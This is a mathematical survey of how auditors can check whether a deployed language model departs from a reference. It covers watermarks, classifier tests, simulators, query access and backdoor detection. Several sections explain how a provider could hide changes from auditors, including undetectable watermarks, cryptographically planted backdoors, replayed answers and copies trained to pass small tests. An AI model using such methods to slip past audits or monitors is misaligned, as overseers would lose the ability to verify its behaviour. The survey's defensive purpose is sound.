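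Later undetectable schemes use pseudorandom error-correcting codes. Their codewords look random without the key, but the key-holder can still read them after some damage. Golowich and Moitra (2024) designed an undetectable watermark that survives when an adversary inserts, deletes or replaces a constant fraction of the text. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* uses such a code to choose the random starting point from which the model produces an image.

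### What the theorems rest on

Christ and colleagues' theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplication is a candidate, since no one knows an efficient way to recover two large factors from their product. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, and pseudorandom functions can be built from these generators. Vadhan notes that none of these can exist unless P ≠ NP, and that it is not known whether a proof of P ≠ NP would be enough to show that they exist. Goldberg and colleagues write that it remains unknown whether the hard problems of complexity theory can support secure cryptography.

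Any such construction must assume that one-way functions exist. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* (2002) states that they exist if and only if there are two distributions that efficient programs can sample, that are statistically far apart, and that no efficient test can distinguish.

The assumption is necessary because the provider also has limited computing power. Without that limit, a service could return a random entry from a table of 2⁸⁹ random 256-bit strings. By a counting argument that Vadhan gives, the table would almost certainly be such that no test with a program shorter than 2⁵⁰ bits has advantage above 2⁻²⁰, however long it runs. This needs no unproved assumption, but nobody could store the table. An efficient provider can do without such assumptions only against much weaker auditors. Vadhan describes a generator that provably fools all circuits of any fixed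 depth, but these circuits cannot work out whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, which a laptop can do instantly.

Some of the later watermarks need a stronger assumption. According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), researchers have built pseudorandom codes by assuming that learning parity with noise is hard even for algorithms with nearly exponential running time. Learning parity with noise means recovering a hidden string of bits from many statements about whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even, when some of the statements are wrong.

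The theorems are also asymptotic, and in practice the size of λ matters. In Christ and colleagues' scheme, the detector raises an alarm when the score of L bits exceeds L + λ√L. With λ = 128, even a text of fair coin flips reaches this threshold on average only after about 34,000 bits, and ordinary prose needs more because it is far more predictable. A provider could set λ to 20, which lowers the figure for coin flips to about 830 bits. But then openings may start to repeat after about a thousand answers to the same prompt, and two answers with the same opening will match word for word to the end, which an auditor could look for.

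Watermarks built from pseudorandom codes can also be detected at practical sizes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found that about four million operations are enough to detect the watermark for some settings of the only practical design.

The theorems hold only if the auditor does not have the key. Christ and colleagues point out that a provider can publish the key so that anyone can run the detector. An inspector with the right to demand the key could detect this kind of departure from one long answer, even though an outsider without the key could not detect it from a million answers.

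### Fine-tuning and compression

In all these cases, someone deliberately hid the departure. Such concealment is not limited to watermarks. Christ and colleagues cite work from 2022 that used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors in neural networks. Most of the changes that worry a customer have more ordinary causes. The provider may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples) or compressed it by rounding its weights. There is no proof that either process produces a model that is far from the reference but that efficient tests cannot distinguish from it.

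There is some reason to expect that an auditor with limited computing power can detect fine-tuning. Training adjusts the weights to improve a score that a computer can calculate. If the score improves noticeably on the model's answers, then calculating it is an efficient test with a noticeable advantage. The auditor may not know which score the provider used or which prompts to try, but a good guess can supply both, whereas guessing a 128-bit key is infeasible. Compression is a little different because engineers try to keep the usual scores unchanged, so a compressed model may well pass a standard benchmark. But the engineers have no motive to disguise other changes, and no secret key hides the rounding errors.

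This argument suggests that efficient tests are likely to find such changes, but it does not prove that they always will. Goldberg and colleagues similarly note that, under cryptographic conjectures, the most general learning problems are intractable, but restricted ones are more likely to have efficient algorithms. Experiments are needed to determine whether efficient tests can detect the differences left by fine-tuning and compression. If an audit does not detect that a provider has rounded the weights, the first explanations to consider are a small difference, too few answers or badly chosen prompts.

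## How does an auditor find a test that works, and what does more computing power buy?

An auditor who suspects that a provider has compressed a model, but doesn't know which feature of the answers would reveal it, can train a classifier to find one. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. The auditor sends the same prompts to the reference and the deployed model, labels each answer with the model it came from, and trains the classifier on these answers. If the classifier then identifies the origin of new answers more accurately than chance, the two models differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) described this use of classifiers as simple but relatively unexplored.

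Suppose the auditor has 2,000 answers from each model, trains the classifier on 1,000 from each and tests it on the rest. If the models are identical, the classifier will be right on about half the test answers, and its measured accuracy will exceed 51.9% by chance less than 5% of the time. If its true accuracy is 55%, its measured accuracy will almost always exceed 51.9%. With equal numbers of answers from each model, accuracy is 1/2 plus half the advantage, so 55% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of 0.10.

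The auditor must test the classifier on answers held out from training, because a large classifier can memorise which model produced each training answer, even when the two models are the same. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that such a test cannot use the full sample, which is a problem when data are scarce, and that it loses power because accuracy is a coarse measure.

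A classifier that outputs probabilities loses less information than one that outputs only labels. If it gives probability c that an answer came from the deployed model, then c/(1 − c) estimates how many times likelier the answer is under Q than under P. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds a test on this relation. Multiplying the ratios over a batch gives the best possible test if c is exact, and an approximation to it otherwise.

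The prompts have to match too. If the reference answers come from last year's logs and the deployed model's answers come from today's traffic, a classifier may detect only that customers now ask different questions. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) corrects for this by weighting one sample by the ratio of the prompt frequencies. With the right weights, every classifier has accuracy 1/2 when the two models respond alike.

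### Searching for a test

Bun and colleagues apply the link between accuracy and advantage to a whole class of tests. The classifier with the lowest error on an equal mixture of answers from the two models is also the test with the largest advantage. Finding the best test is therefore the same problem as finding the best classifier, and its difficulty depends on the class.

Some searches for a working test are easy. One of the University of Ottawa samplers outputs eight bits and makes at least two of three secret positions equal to 1. If an auditor checks all 56 possible triples of positions against thirty outputs, the right triple will almost certainly be the only one with at least two ones in every output. Finding it reduces the number of samples needed for later tests. That number is 1/H² up to a constant factor, and 1/H² is about 43 for counting all the ones and about 3.4 for checking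 the right triple. A laptop can still check all of the roughly 166 million triples in a 1,000-bit string.

Now suppose the secret is a set of about 500 positions in a string of 1,000 bits. The number of ones in those positions is even in 90% of the deployed model's outputs and in half of the reference's. An auditor who knows the set can simply check whether that number is even, which gives an advantage of 0.4 with one output and 0.9 with twelve. A few thousand outputs contain enough information to identify the set, but there is no known practical way to do it. There are nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, too many to try one by one, and a faster search would have to solve learning parity with noise, the problem that some watermark designers assume is hard.

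In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied the same difficulty in audits for discrimination. In their example, race and gender are independent and evenly split, and a classifier approves only black men and white women. It approves half of each gender and half of each race, yet it rejects every black woman. As in the two-bit example, an auditor can detect the pattern only by checking both attributes together.

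With d yes-or-no attributes, combinations define 2ᵈ groups. About d/ε² people are enough to estimate the approval rates of all the groups, so the amount of data is manageable. The computation is harder because 40 attributes already define about a trillion groups. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation in any group of a given class is equivalent to weak agnostic learning of that class, which means finding a rule in the class that predicts the outcome noticeably better than chance, without assuming that any rule predicts it perfectly. This problem is computationally hard in the worst case, even when every group is a simple combination of attributes such as "black and female and over 60".

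The equivalence also helps auditors, because it holds separately for each dataset. If an ordinary learning method finds a good rule in the data, it has found a violation. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions as the learning method on a dataset about communities and crime, and defined each group by whether a weighted sum of 18 attributes passed a threshold. They trained classifiers whose false positive rates were roughly equal across these groups, as far as the regressions could detect.

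Some classes of tests come with guarantees. Bun and colleagues start from learning algorithms that either find a nearly optimal rule or report that the data do not follow the assumed distribution. They turn each algorithm into an identity test with a similar running time. When the reference is n fair bits, for example, they can test against all decision trees of size s in time n^O(log(s/ε)). Text from a language model does not resemble fair bits, so a classifier trained on real answers has no such guarantee. If the classifier finds no difference, the training may have missed one.

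### A simulator for every function

How much could an auditor detect with the best test of a given size, ignoring the effort needed to find it? Complexity theorists measure a test's size by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it. Their main tool is the regularity lemma, which Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in a general form in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009).

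Let g(x) be the probability that a model answers yes to prompt x. The function g may be arbitrarily complicated. For every size s and every ε, there is a simulator h such that every function f with a circuit of size s satisfies

| E[ f(x) · (g(x) − h(x)) ] | ≤ ε,

where E is the average over random prompts. In the version that Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, use, h has a circuit of size O(s/ε²). No test of size s that sees a random prompt with one answer can tell g's answers from h's with advantage above ε. Researchers say that h fools these tests.

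A simplified version of one proof builds h through repeated corrections. It starts with h(x) = 1/2 for every prompt. If the average in the formula is above ε for some f of size s, the proof adds ε·f to h and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the average is below −ε, it subtracts ε·f instead and clips in the same way. Each correction lowers the mean squared difference between g and h by at least 2ε² − ε² = ε². The difference starts at no more than 1/4, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections. For ε = 0.05, h therefore combines at most 100 small functions, however complicated g is.

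A simulator can fool tests without copying the function. Suppose a service fixed its yes-or-no answer to each prompt in advance by flipping a coin. A simulator that flips a new coin each time would fool every small test, even though it would disagree with the service on half of the prompts. An auditor could tell the two apart by repeating a prompt, but the lemma covers only tests that see one answer to a randomly drawn prompt.

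For long answers to a single prompt, a provider could use an even cruder imitation and replay recorded answers from the reference. Small tests that are applied to one answer at a time would miss this. Trevisan and colleagues, crediting Elad Verbin, note that a stored list of random samples from a distribution fools all circuits of size s if it has about s entries times a polynomial in 1/ε. As with a fixed list of features, the required length depends on the number of tests only through its logarithm, and the logarithm of the number of circuits of size s is roughly s. Comparing answers with each other works much better. If the list has a million entries and the reference almost never repeats itself, an auditor who sends the prompt about 1,200 times has an even chance of seeing an exact repeat.

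In general, a simulator has to be larger than the tests it fools. Trevisan and colleagues show that for every size s there is a function g that no simulator of size s can imitate undetected. The function g itself serves as the test, and its circuit is only polynomially larger than s. Dwork, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, conclude that no small predictor can fool all polynomial-size tests, so prediction has no counterpart to a pseudorandom generator. A generator can fool tests much larger than itself, but it only has to imitate uniform randomness. So for some references, an auditor with enough extra computing power can expose any substitute of a given size.

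Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, avoid this obstacle by fixing the function g before choosing the size s. The g that defeats simulators of size s depends on s, but once g is fixed, there is some s at which a simulator of size s fools even tests of size s¹⁰⁰. They call this a supersimulator. If larger tests detect a simulator, adding those tests to it makes it bigger and noticeably more accurate. This can happen only about 1/ε² times, so the simulator must eventually reach a size at which the larger tests fail. At that size, an auditor gains almost nothing by raising the size of the tests from s to s¹⁰⁰. But for prompts of n bits and ε = 0.1, the theorem only places s between n and about n to the power 10³⁰⁰, so it cannot show whether a particular service has reached such a size.

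### Proxy distributions

Similar methods extend the sample counts for unlimited auditors to limited ones. Let Advₛ(k) be the largest advantage of any circuit of size s on k independent answers. Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, replace P and Q with simpler proxy distributions P̃ and Q̃. On one answer, no circuit of size s can tell a proxy from its original with advantage above ε. In the tighter version by Dwork and Tankala,

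Advₛ(k) − kε ≤ TV(P̃ᵏ, Q̃ᵏ) ≤ Advₛ′(k) + kε,

where P̃ᵏ and Q̃ᵏ are batches of k answers from the proxies and s′ = O(sk/ε²) + (k/ε)^O(1).

By the left inequality, a circuit of size s with k real answers can do at most kε better than an unlimited auditor with the proxies. By the right inequality, some circuit of the larger size s′ does almost as well on the real answers as the unlimited auditor does on the proxies. The error kε comes from the hybrid argument, which replaces the answers with their proxies one at a time.

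To keep the error at 0.1 with 100 answers, ε must be 0.001. If we ignore constants and the second term of s′, the improved theorem then leaves a factor of about 10⁸ in circuit size between the auditor it limits and the larger one it helps. The original bound by Marcussen and colleagues has 1/ε⁶ in place of 1/ε², which would make that factor 10²⁰.

Marcussen and colleagues build the proxies from the quantity that a trained classifier estimates, the probability that a given answer came from Q rather than P. They divide all possible answers into about 1/ε parts so that, in all but very rare parts, no circuit of size s can estimate this probability noticeably better than by giving every answer in the part the same estimate. They sample from Q̃ by choosing a part as often as Q's answers fall into it, then drawing an answer from an equal mixture of P and Q within that part. P̃ differs only in choosing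 each part as often as P's answers fall into it.

The best test on the proxies needs only a small table. Suppose there were just three parts:

| Part | Share under P̃ | Share under Q̃ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

An auditor who sees five answers from parts C, C, A, B and A multiplies 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 to get 1.44. Since this is above 1, the batch is more likely under Q̃, and the auditor reports a departure. Each real distribution gives every part the same share as its proxy does, so the test has exactly the same advantage on the real answers.

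The number of answers a limited auditor needs is therefore on the order of 1/δ², where δ, which Marcussen and colleagues call the pseudo-Hellinger distance, is the smallest Hellinger distance between any pair of proxies that meets the conditions. For the secure generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, both proxies can be uniform randomness, so δ is 0 and more answers help only through the error term kε. For an unlimited auditor, the only valid proxies are P and Q themselves, which are almost as far apart as possible. Between these extremes, more computing power can increase δ and so reduce the number of answers needed, as when the auditor of the eight-bit sampler checks the right triple instead of counting all the ones.

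These results show that a good test exists, but not how to find it. The table is built into the circuit, but the auditor still has to find the partition and fill in the ratios. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out a similar gap in the regularity lemma, where learning a simulator from samples may be hard even when the original function is easy to compute.

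Dwork and Tankala also use supersimulators to replace s and s′ with a single size on both sides of the inequality. That size depends on P and Q and can be anywhere from s to s times k^O(1/ε²). With k = 100 answers and ε = 0.001, taking the hidden constant as 1, the upper end is s times 10^2,000,000.

### What a small auditor can check

So far the auditor has compared two fixed distributions. Many audits instead test whether a model has some property, such as refusing all requests of a certain kind. Let f(x) be 1 if the service refuses prompt x and 0 if it answers, and suppose it always treats the same prompt the same way. The auditor sees m random prompts, each with its label f(x). With probability at least 2/3, a valid test must accept if f has the property and reject if every function with the property differs from f on more than a fraction ε of prompts.

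Dwork and Tankala characterise the properties that small circuits can test from few samples. If a circuit of size s can test a property with m samples, then the property is nearly equivalent to one that depends only on the average of f within each part of some partition of the prompts. A circuit of size 2^O(m)·s can compute which part a prompt belongs to. Conversely, if a property depends only on the averages over k parts, and a circuit of size s can compute which part a prompt belongs to, then a circuit of size (k/ε)^O(1)·s + (k/ε)^O(k) can test the property with (k/ε)^O(1) samples. They call this dependence on averages structured symmetry, because rearranging the labels within a part doesn't change whether f has the property.

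An auditor can therefore check refusal rates on medical questions, on questions in French, or on any modest number of categories that a program can recognise. The auditor can check agreement with a deterministic reference in the same way, by dividing the prompts into those the reference refuses, where f should average 1, and those it answers, where f should average 0. To do this, the auditor must be able to compute the reference's decision on each prompt.

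Consistency does not fit the characterisation, which covers only auditors whose prompts arrive at random. Suppose all 60-bit prompts are paired so that partners differ only in the first bit, and a service is consistent if it gives both partners the same label. One service has assigned a fixed random label to each pair, so it is consistent. Another has assigned one to each prompt separately, so it is inconsistent on about half of the pairs. In a random sample, the labels from both services look like fair coin flips until the sample includes two partners, which takes about a billion prompts. An auditor who can choose the prompts can send both partners and compare their labels.

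It also has little bearing on audits of ordinary size, because the number of parts can be as large as 2^(2^O(m)). If the hidden constant is 1, five samples allow about four billion parts. For larger m, Dwork and Tankala prove the weaker result that the property amounts to being indistinguishable from at least one simulator in some set, where each simulator has a circuit of size O(m²s).

The main theorem concerns Boolean functions of uniformly random bit strings, whereas a language model gives long, random answers. Dwork and Tankala extend it to other distributions, but only those known in advance to be spread over a large share of all possible outcomes, and realistic text occupies a tiny fraction of all possible strings. The theory also becomes harder to apply as labels get longer. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) divides inputs into parts for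 labels of ℓ bits and bounds the number of parts by O(1/ε) to the power 2^ℓ − 1. With ε = 0.1 and the constant taken as 1, the bound is 10 parts for a yes-or-no label and ten million for a three-bit label. A single token from the Qwen vocabulary needs more than 17 bits, which makes the exponent greater than 131,000. An auditor who wants to use this theory should therefore reduce each answer to a yes or no before testing it.

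### Turning a test into a better model

In the proof of the regularity lemma, every successful test becomes a correction to the simulator. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. The reference p is the distribution of training documents, each n tokens long, and q is the model. A distinguisher d reads the start of a document and the next k tokens, and returns 1 to flag those k tokens as the model's. Its advantage α is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than the real ones, averaged over all positions in the document.

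They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = E[ log(p(x)/q(x)) ], averaged over documents x drawn from p.

The model's divergence from p is its training loss on a whole document minus the lowest loss any model could have. If d has advantage α, there is a corrected model whose divergence from p is lower by at least α²n/4k.

The correction divides the document into blocks of k tokens. Within each block, it multiplies the model's probability for every flagged continuation by e^−α, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If d flags real text at rate r and the model's text at rate r + α, lowering these probabilities raises the loss by αr, because some real text is flagged too. Rescaling lowers the loss by at least α(r + α) − α²/2, so the net improvement is at least α²/2 per block. About n/k blocks would give α²n/(2k), and Cao and Vempala's bound is half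 of that. They choose where the first block starts so that the blocks have at least the average advantage.

For a document of 1,000 tokens, a distinguisher with advantage 0.1 on windows of 20 tokens guarantees only that the loss can be reduced by 0.125 over the whole document, or 0.000125 per token. A model whose loss is only slightly too high could therefore still be easy to detect. Conversely, Cao and Vempala show that the advantage α is at most √(kD/2n), where k is the window length, n is the document length and D is the excess loss over the document. If the excess loss is 0.001 per token, no test of any size on 20-token windows has an advantage above 0.1.

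The proof of the main theorem uses a distinguisher to correct the model. If a small distinguisher could detect the model, a slightly larger network could contain both and have a lower loss. So if training a slightly larger network barely reduces the loss, no small distinguisher has a large advantage against the original model. The procedure picks a network size at random, trains a network of that size to its minimum loss, and repeats the training at the next size up. If the loss falls by less than ε²/4k per token, the first model is good enough. Two sizes suffice with probability at least 0.9, and nobody needs to know in advance which distinguisher might detect the model.

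The resulting model fools every distinguisher of size ℓ on windows of k tokens, up to advantage ε. Its size is O(k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴), which doesn't depend on the length of the document. If the distinguisher takes time τ, the bound on the model's running time is τ·(k2ᵏ)^O(k/ε²), which is exponential in about k²/ε². For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, with the hidden constant taken as 1, this is about 10⁴⁰¹⁰ times τ.

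The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, but not transformers, the design behind today's large language models. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

In an audit, p could be the reference model's answers and q a copy that the provider trained on them. The theorem then suggests that a well-trained copy could pass many small tests on short passages, even if the provider never saw the tests. An auditor can respond with larger tests or longer passages, or can look for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Factoring, which Cao and Vempala mention, is one such task. A document can state the product of two large primes and then list the primes. A small program can check the list by multiplying, but a model given only the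 product has to factor it. If factoring is hard, no efficient model can pass this test for large numbers, so the general theorem cannot avoid a running time that grows faster than any polynomial in k.

### Evaluators that learn and evaluators that perceive

Murty and colleagues describe both sides of such a contest as learners. The first learner receives m samples of an ability, such as questions with acceptable answers, and produces a model. The second receives n separate samples and produces an evaluator, which questions the model over several rounds and then accepts or rejects it. The first learner is pseudointelligent against the second if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the evaluator's advantage in distinguishing the model from the real ability is at most ε.

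Murty and colleagues offer this as a definition and leave theorems relating m to n for future work. Under this definition, a fixed benchmark is an evaluator that has memorised its samples, and a model can pass it by learning shortcuts that happen to give the right answers. The requirement for separate samples also rules out a common form of self-evaluation, in which the trained model is its own evaluator. A classifier two-sample test is one way to learn an evaluator, and it has known error rates, which the general definition lacks.

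*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves theorems, but its model leaves out computation. It describes each agent by the inputs the agent can tell apart. Inputs that look the same to an agent form one cell, and the cells partition all inputs. The single axiom is that an agent's reply depends only on which cell the input is in. The axiom also covers random replies if the random seed counts as part of the input.

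If a model cannot distinguish "mean" from "median", it must give the same reply to two questions that differ only in that word, so an evaluator that can distinguish them can expose the model by asking both. A model that distinguishes every pair of inputs the evaluator does, and more, can reply as if it made only the evaluator's distinctions. Mahran proves that such a model makes all the distinctions it needs for any test this evaluator can grade, as long as every input has at least one acceptable reply. Passing therefore shows that the model makes at least certain distinctions, but never that it makes no others. A second evaluator helps only if it distinguishes some pair of inputs that the first does not.

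Mahran's echo test sends the model an input and accepts any reply that the evaluator cannot distinguish from that input. If the model confuses two inputs that the evaluator can tell apart, it gives both the same reply, which cannot match both, so it fails once the evaluator has tried both. No test that the evaluator can grade reveals more about which distinctions a model draws. But a program that copies its input always passes, so the test does not measure competence. The test is also guaranteed to catch such confusions only if the evaluator tries every input, which is impossible for prompts of realistic length.

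These partitions differ from those in Dwork and Tankala's theorem, where a small circuit must be able to compute the parts. Mahran puts no limit on the computation agents can use to work out a reply from what they perceive. An auditor who can read 256 bits can tell any two 256-bit strings apart and so has the finest possible partition in Mahran's sense, but still cannot tell a secure generator's output from random bits.

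## What does each kind of access add?

Two auditors with equal computing power can reach different verdicts if one has only a file of old answers and the other can query the model or read its weights. *Outcome Indistinguishability* compares four levels of access for programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes. In its main example, a medical board audits a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving five years. The board receives patient files with outcomes that are either all real or all simulated by tossing a coin for each patient, weighted by the program's prediction. The program passes if no test in the board's class distinguishes real outcomes from simulated ones with advantage above ε.

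| What the board sees | Counterpart in a model audit | Size at which some program passes |
|---|---|---|
| Files and outcomes | Recorded answers | O(s/ε²) |
| Also the predictions for those patients | Recorded answers with the model's probabilities | O(s/ε²) |
| Also a prediction for any patient it asks about | An interface | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| Also the program's code | The weights | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

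Here s is the size of the tests, q is the number of queries each test makes, and d is the number of bits in a patient's file. In the last row, the tests may also grow as a fixed power of the length of the program's description. The sizes in the last column are enough no matter how complicated the real outcomes are.

Seeing the predictions helps when a program is right on average but wrong about individuals. Suppose every patient has an even chance of survival, but the program gives half of them a 90% chance and the other half 10%. It chooses the halves using a scrambled function of the patient's file that no test in the board's class can reproduce. About half the patients survive in both the real and the simulated data, so the board can't tell the two apart from the outcomes alone. If it also sees the predictions, it can count how often the outcome that the program predicted as more likely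 occurs. That is 90% of the time in the simulated data and 50% in the real data, an advantage of 0.4.

Queries make a much larger difference. If the hidden constants are taken as 1, then for ε = 0.1 and tests that make ten queries, the size in the table rises from 100s to 10¹⁰⁰s. The construction corrects the program repeatedly, as in the proof of the regularity lemma. But each test now queries the program, so every corrected version must contain q copies of the previous one, and the size grows by a factor of about q per round.

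Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. *Outcome Indistinguishability* assumes a conjecture about the time needed to count groups of k mutually connected points in a network. If the conjecture holds, then for some outcomes, tests that take roughly d³ steps on a network of d points catch every program that takes fewer than about d^(αk) steps, where α > 0 is a constant and the permitted advantage is 1/(100k).

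The auditor does this by checking the program's answers to harder questions against its answers to easier ones. Suppose a program reports how many groups of five mutual acquaintances there are among 1,000 people. For each person, the auditor asks how many groups of four there are among that person's acquaintances. The sum of the replies, divided by five, should match the program's original answer, because each group of five is counted once for each member. The auditor can check the counts of four against counts of three in the same way, and continue down to a case small enough to count directly. The actual construction uses yes-or-no outcomes and a method of correcting occasional wrong replies. An auditor with a file of old answers can't do this, because the file is unlikely to contain the necessary questions. *Outcome Indistinguishability* therefore offers the result as scientific support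 for giving auditors at least query access to risk-scoring programs, such as those that American courts use.

The comparison with model audits is inexact in three ways. Forecasters can observe nature's outcomes but cannot query nature, whereas an auditor with published weights can run the reference at will. The theorems cover single yes-or-no outcomes, not long texts. And a forecaster would be satisfied with a small program that passes every test, even if its probabilities are far from the true ones, but a customer who has paid for the reference would not want a cheap substitute, even one that does the same.

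### Measuring distance through an interface

A query to the board's program returns a probability, but an ordinary chat service returns only text. Price and colleagues work out how much this difference matters to an auditor who wants to estimate, to within ε, the total variation distance between two models for texts of n tokens. The auditor may fix any opening and ask what comes next. K is the largest number of different tokens that can come next after any opening. The developers of the Qwen models recommend sampling from only the 20 likeliest tokens, so K can be about 20 even though the vocabulary has 151,643 tokens.

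| What each query returns | Queries needed, up to constants and logarithms | For n = 50, K = 20, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | n²K/ε² | 5,000,000 |
| Exact probabilities of all next tokens | n/ε² | 5,000 |
| Probabilities with relative noise σ | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 7,500 if σ = 0.1 |

Because the auditor can choose the openings, all three numbers are far smaller than the more than 10³² whole texts the identity test would need here in the worst case. An earlier method by Meel, Kumar and Pote also used chosen openings, but its bound of n³m/ε⁵, where m is the vocabulary size, comes to almost 2 × 10¹⁵ for a Qwen model.

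With exact probabilities, the auditor can use a likelihood-ratio estimator. The distance between the reference P and the deployed model Q is

TV(P, Q) = E[ max(0, 1 − Q(X)/P(X)) ], averaged over texts X drawn from P.

The average equals the distance because weighting each term by P(X) gives P(X) − Q(X) wherever P is larger and zero elsewhere, and these excesses add up to the distance. To compute a term, the auditor draws a text from P and multiplies the next-token probabilities along it to get P(X) and Q(X). For example, if a text has probability 0.020 under P and 0.015 under Q, its term is 1 − 0.015/0.020 = 0.25.

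Every score lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies however many texts are possible. With 150 texts, the average score is within 0.1 of the true distance at least 90% of the time. If the reference is a file of published weights, the auditor can compute the reference's probabilities locally and send the service only 150 × 50 = 7,500 queries.

Price and colleagues prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their proof uses pairs of models that divide texts into blocks by their opening tokens. Within a block, both models follow the same secret path almost to the end. At the last token, they either both choose evenly between two options or make opposite choices. To learn whether the models differ in a block, the auditor has to follow its path, which takes about n queries. Estimating the share of blocks where they differ to within ε takes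 about 1/ε² blocks.

The same low-level effects that shift an honest service's output also make its reported probabilities slightly noisy. The noise level σ² is the variance of the ratio of reported to true probability, averaged over the possible next tokens. Sampling is an extreme case of this noise, since a sampled token is like a report giving that token probability 1 and all others 0. This report is correct on average, and its σ² is at most K − 1. One method therefore covers all three rows of the table.

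The auditor can reduce the noise by asking several times after each opening and averaging the replies. Multiplying the n factors compounds their errors, so longer texts need more repeats. Price and colleagues avoid dividing by an estimate of zero by drawing texts from an equal mixture of the two models and scoring each by |P − Q|/(P + Q), which stays between 0 and 1. With r repeats per opening, the mean squared error of a score is at most proportional to nσ²/r. Giving every text enough repeats would take about n²σ²/ε⁴ queries.

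They remove a factor of 1/ε², apart from logarithms, by using multilevel Monte Carlo. The auditor first scores many texts with few repeats each, which gives a biased estimate. The auditor then scores about half as many texts, each with r repeats and again with 2r, and averages the difference to estimate how far off the first figure was. The next level doubles the repeats and halves the number of texts again. Using the same text for both scores keeps the differences small, and they shrink as r grows, so levels with many repeats need few texts. Each level uses about the same total number of repeats, and the number of levels grows only with log(1/ε).

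For sampled tokens, the best lower bound is about nK/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example, this is 100,000 queries, a fiftieth of the number the method uses. The proof builds the difficult problem of comparing two distributions over K − 1 tokens into a pair of models. At each step, each model emits a sample from its distribution with probability 1/n and a fixed token otherwise. Whether the number of queries required grows with n or n² is an open question.

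In an experiment on an artificial pair of models with texts of 128 binary tokens, Price and colleagues needed about 600 times as many queries with sampling as with exact probabilities to reach a typical error of 0.05. Rare tokens make sampling even harder. In texts generated by a small Qwen model, the least likely token typically had a probability of about 0.0008, so estimating that probability takes a thousand or more samples that continue the same preceding text.

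These methods measure the distribution of text the auditor would get by requesting one token at a time. A service can behave differently when it writes a whole answer. For example, one-token requests remove the undetectable watermark of Christ and colleagues, so the estimated distance from the reference would be close to zero even though, for a fixed key, the distribution of whole answers is far from the reference. The auditor also relies on the service to report the probabilities it actually samples from. Averaging removes independent noise, but not a bias that is the same in every reply.

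### What the weights reveal

An auditor with the weights can compute exact probabilities without the provider's help, and can also study how the model produces an answer, for instance to estimate the risk of rare behaviour from its internal activity. But some questions remain infeasible to answer even with the full code. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) describe a backdoored model that no efficient auditor can tell from a clean one by reading its weights.

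Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the auditor an easier task. The auditor sees one particular input and has to decide whether it activates a backdoor. They define the task as a game over a class of functions that return yes or no:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
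3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class, which must disagree with f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin decides whether the auditor receives f with a random input, or f* with x*. The auditor gets the function's full description and random examples of its behaviour, and must say which case it is.

The auditor never gets both functions. An auditor with a trusted copy of f would only need to run both functions on the input and compare the results. The game therefore models an audit in which the auditor has the deployed code but no reference, as when a developer releases an entirely new model.

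The order of the steps matters. Suppose each function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that returns yes only on x* and an f* that returns yes only on some other random input. In both cases, the auditor would receive a function that returns yes on one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the auditor can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to the companion post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. To win, the auditor learns a replacement for the function from about 1/(5ε) random examples, few enough that they probably include no input where f and f* disagree, and uses that replacement to predict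 the value at the suspicious input. The auditor repeats this with new examples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the function's output. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 examples, and the auditor wins at least 98.5% of the time.

If ε is about 1/d, the attacker can win by taking d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, labelling them at random and flipping the trigger's label. The result is another random labelling, so nothing about it looks odd.

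The general strategy takes exponential time, but it becomes efficient for any class that is efficiently learnable. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time program can use random examples to find, with high probability, a rule whose error is as small as required. The auditor then uses this program to make the predictions. Learnability is not necessary for an efficient defence, because Christiano and colleagues construct classes that an efficient auditor can defend but no efficient program can learn, although in their proof every program has access to a shared random function.

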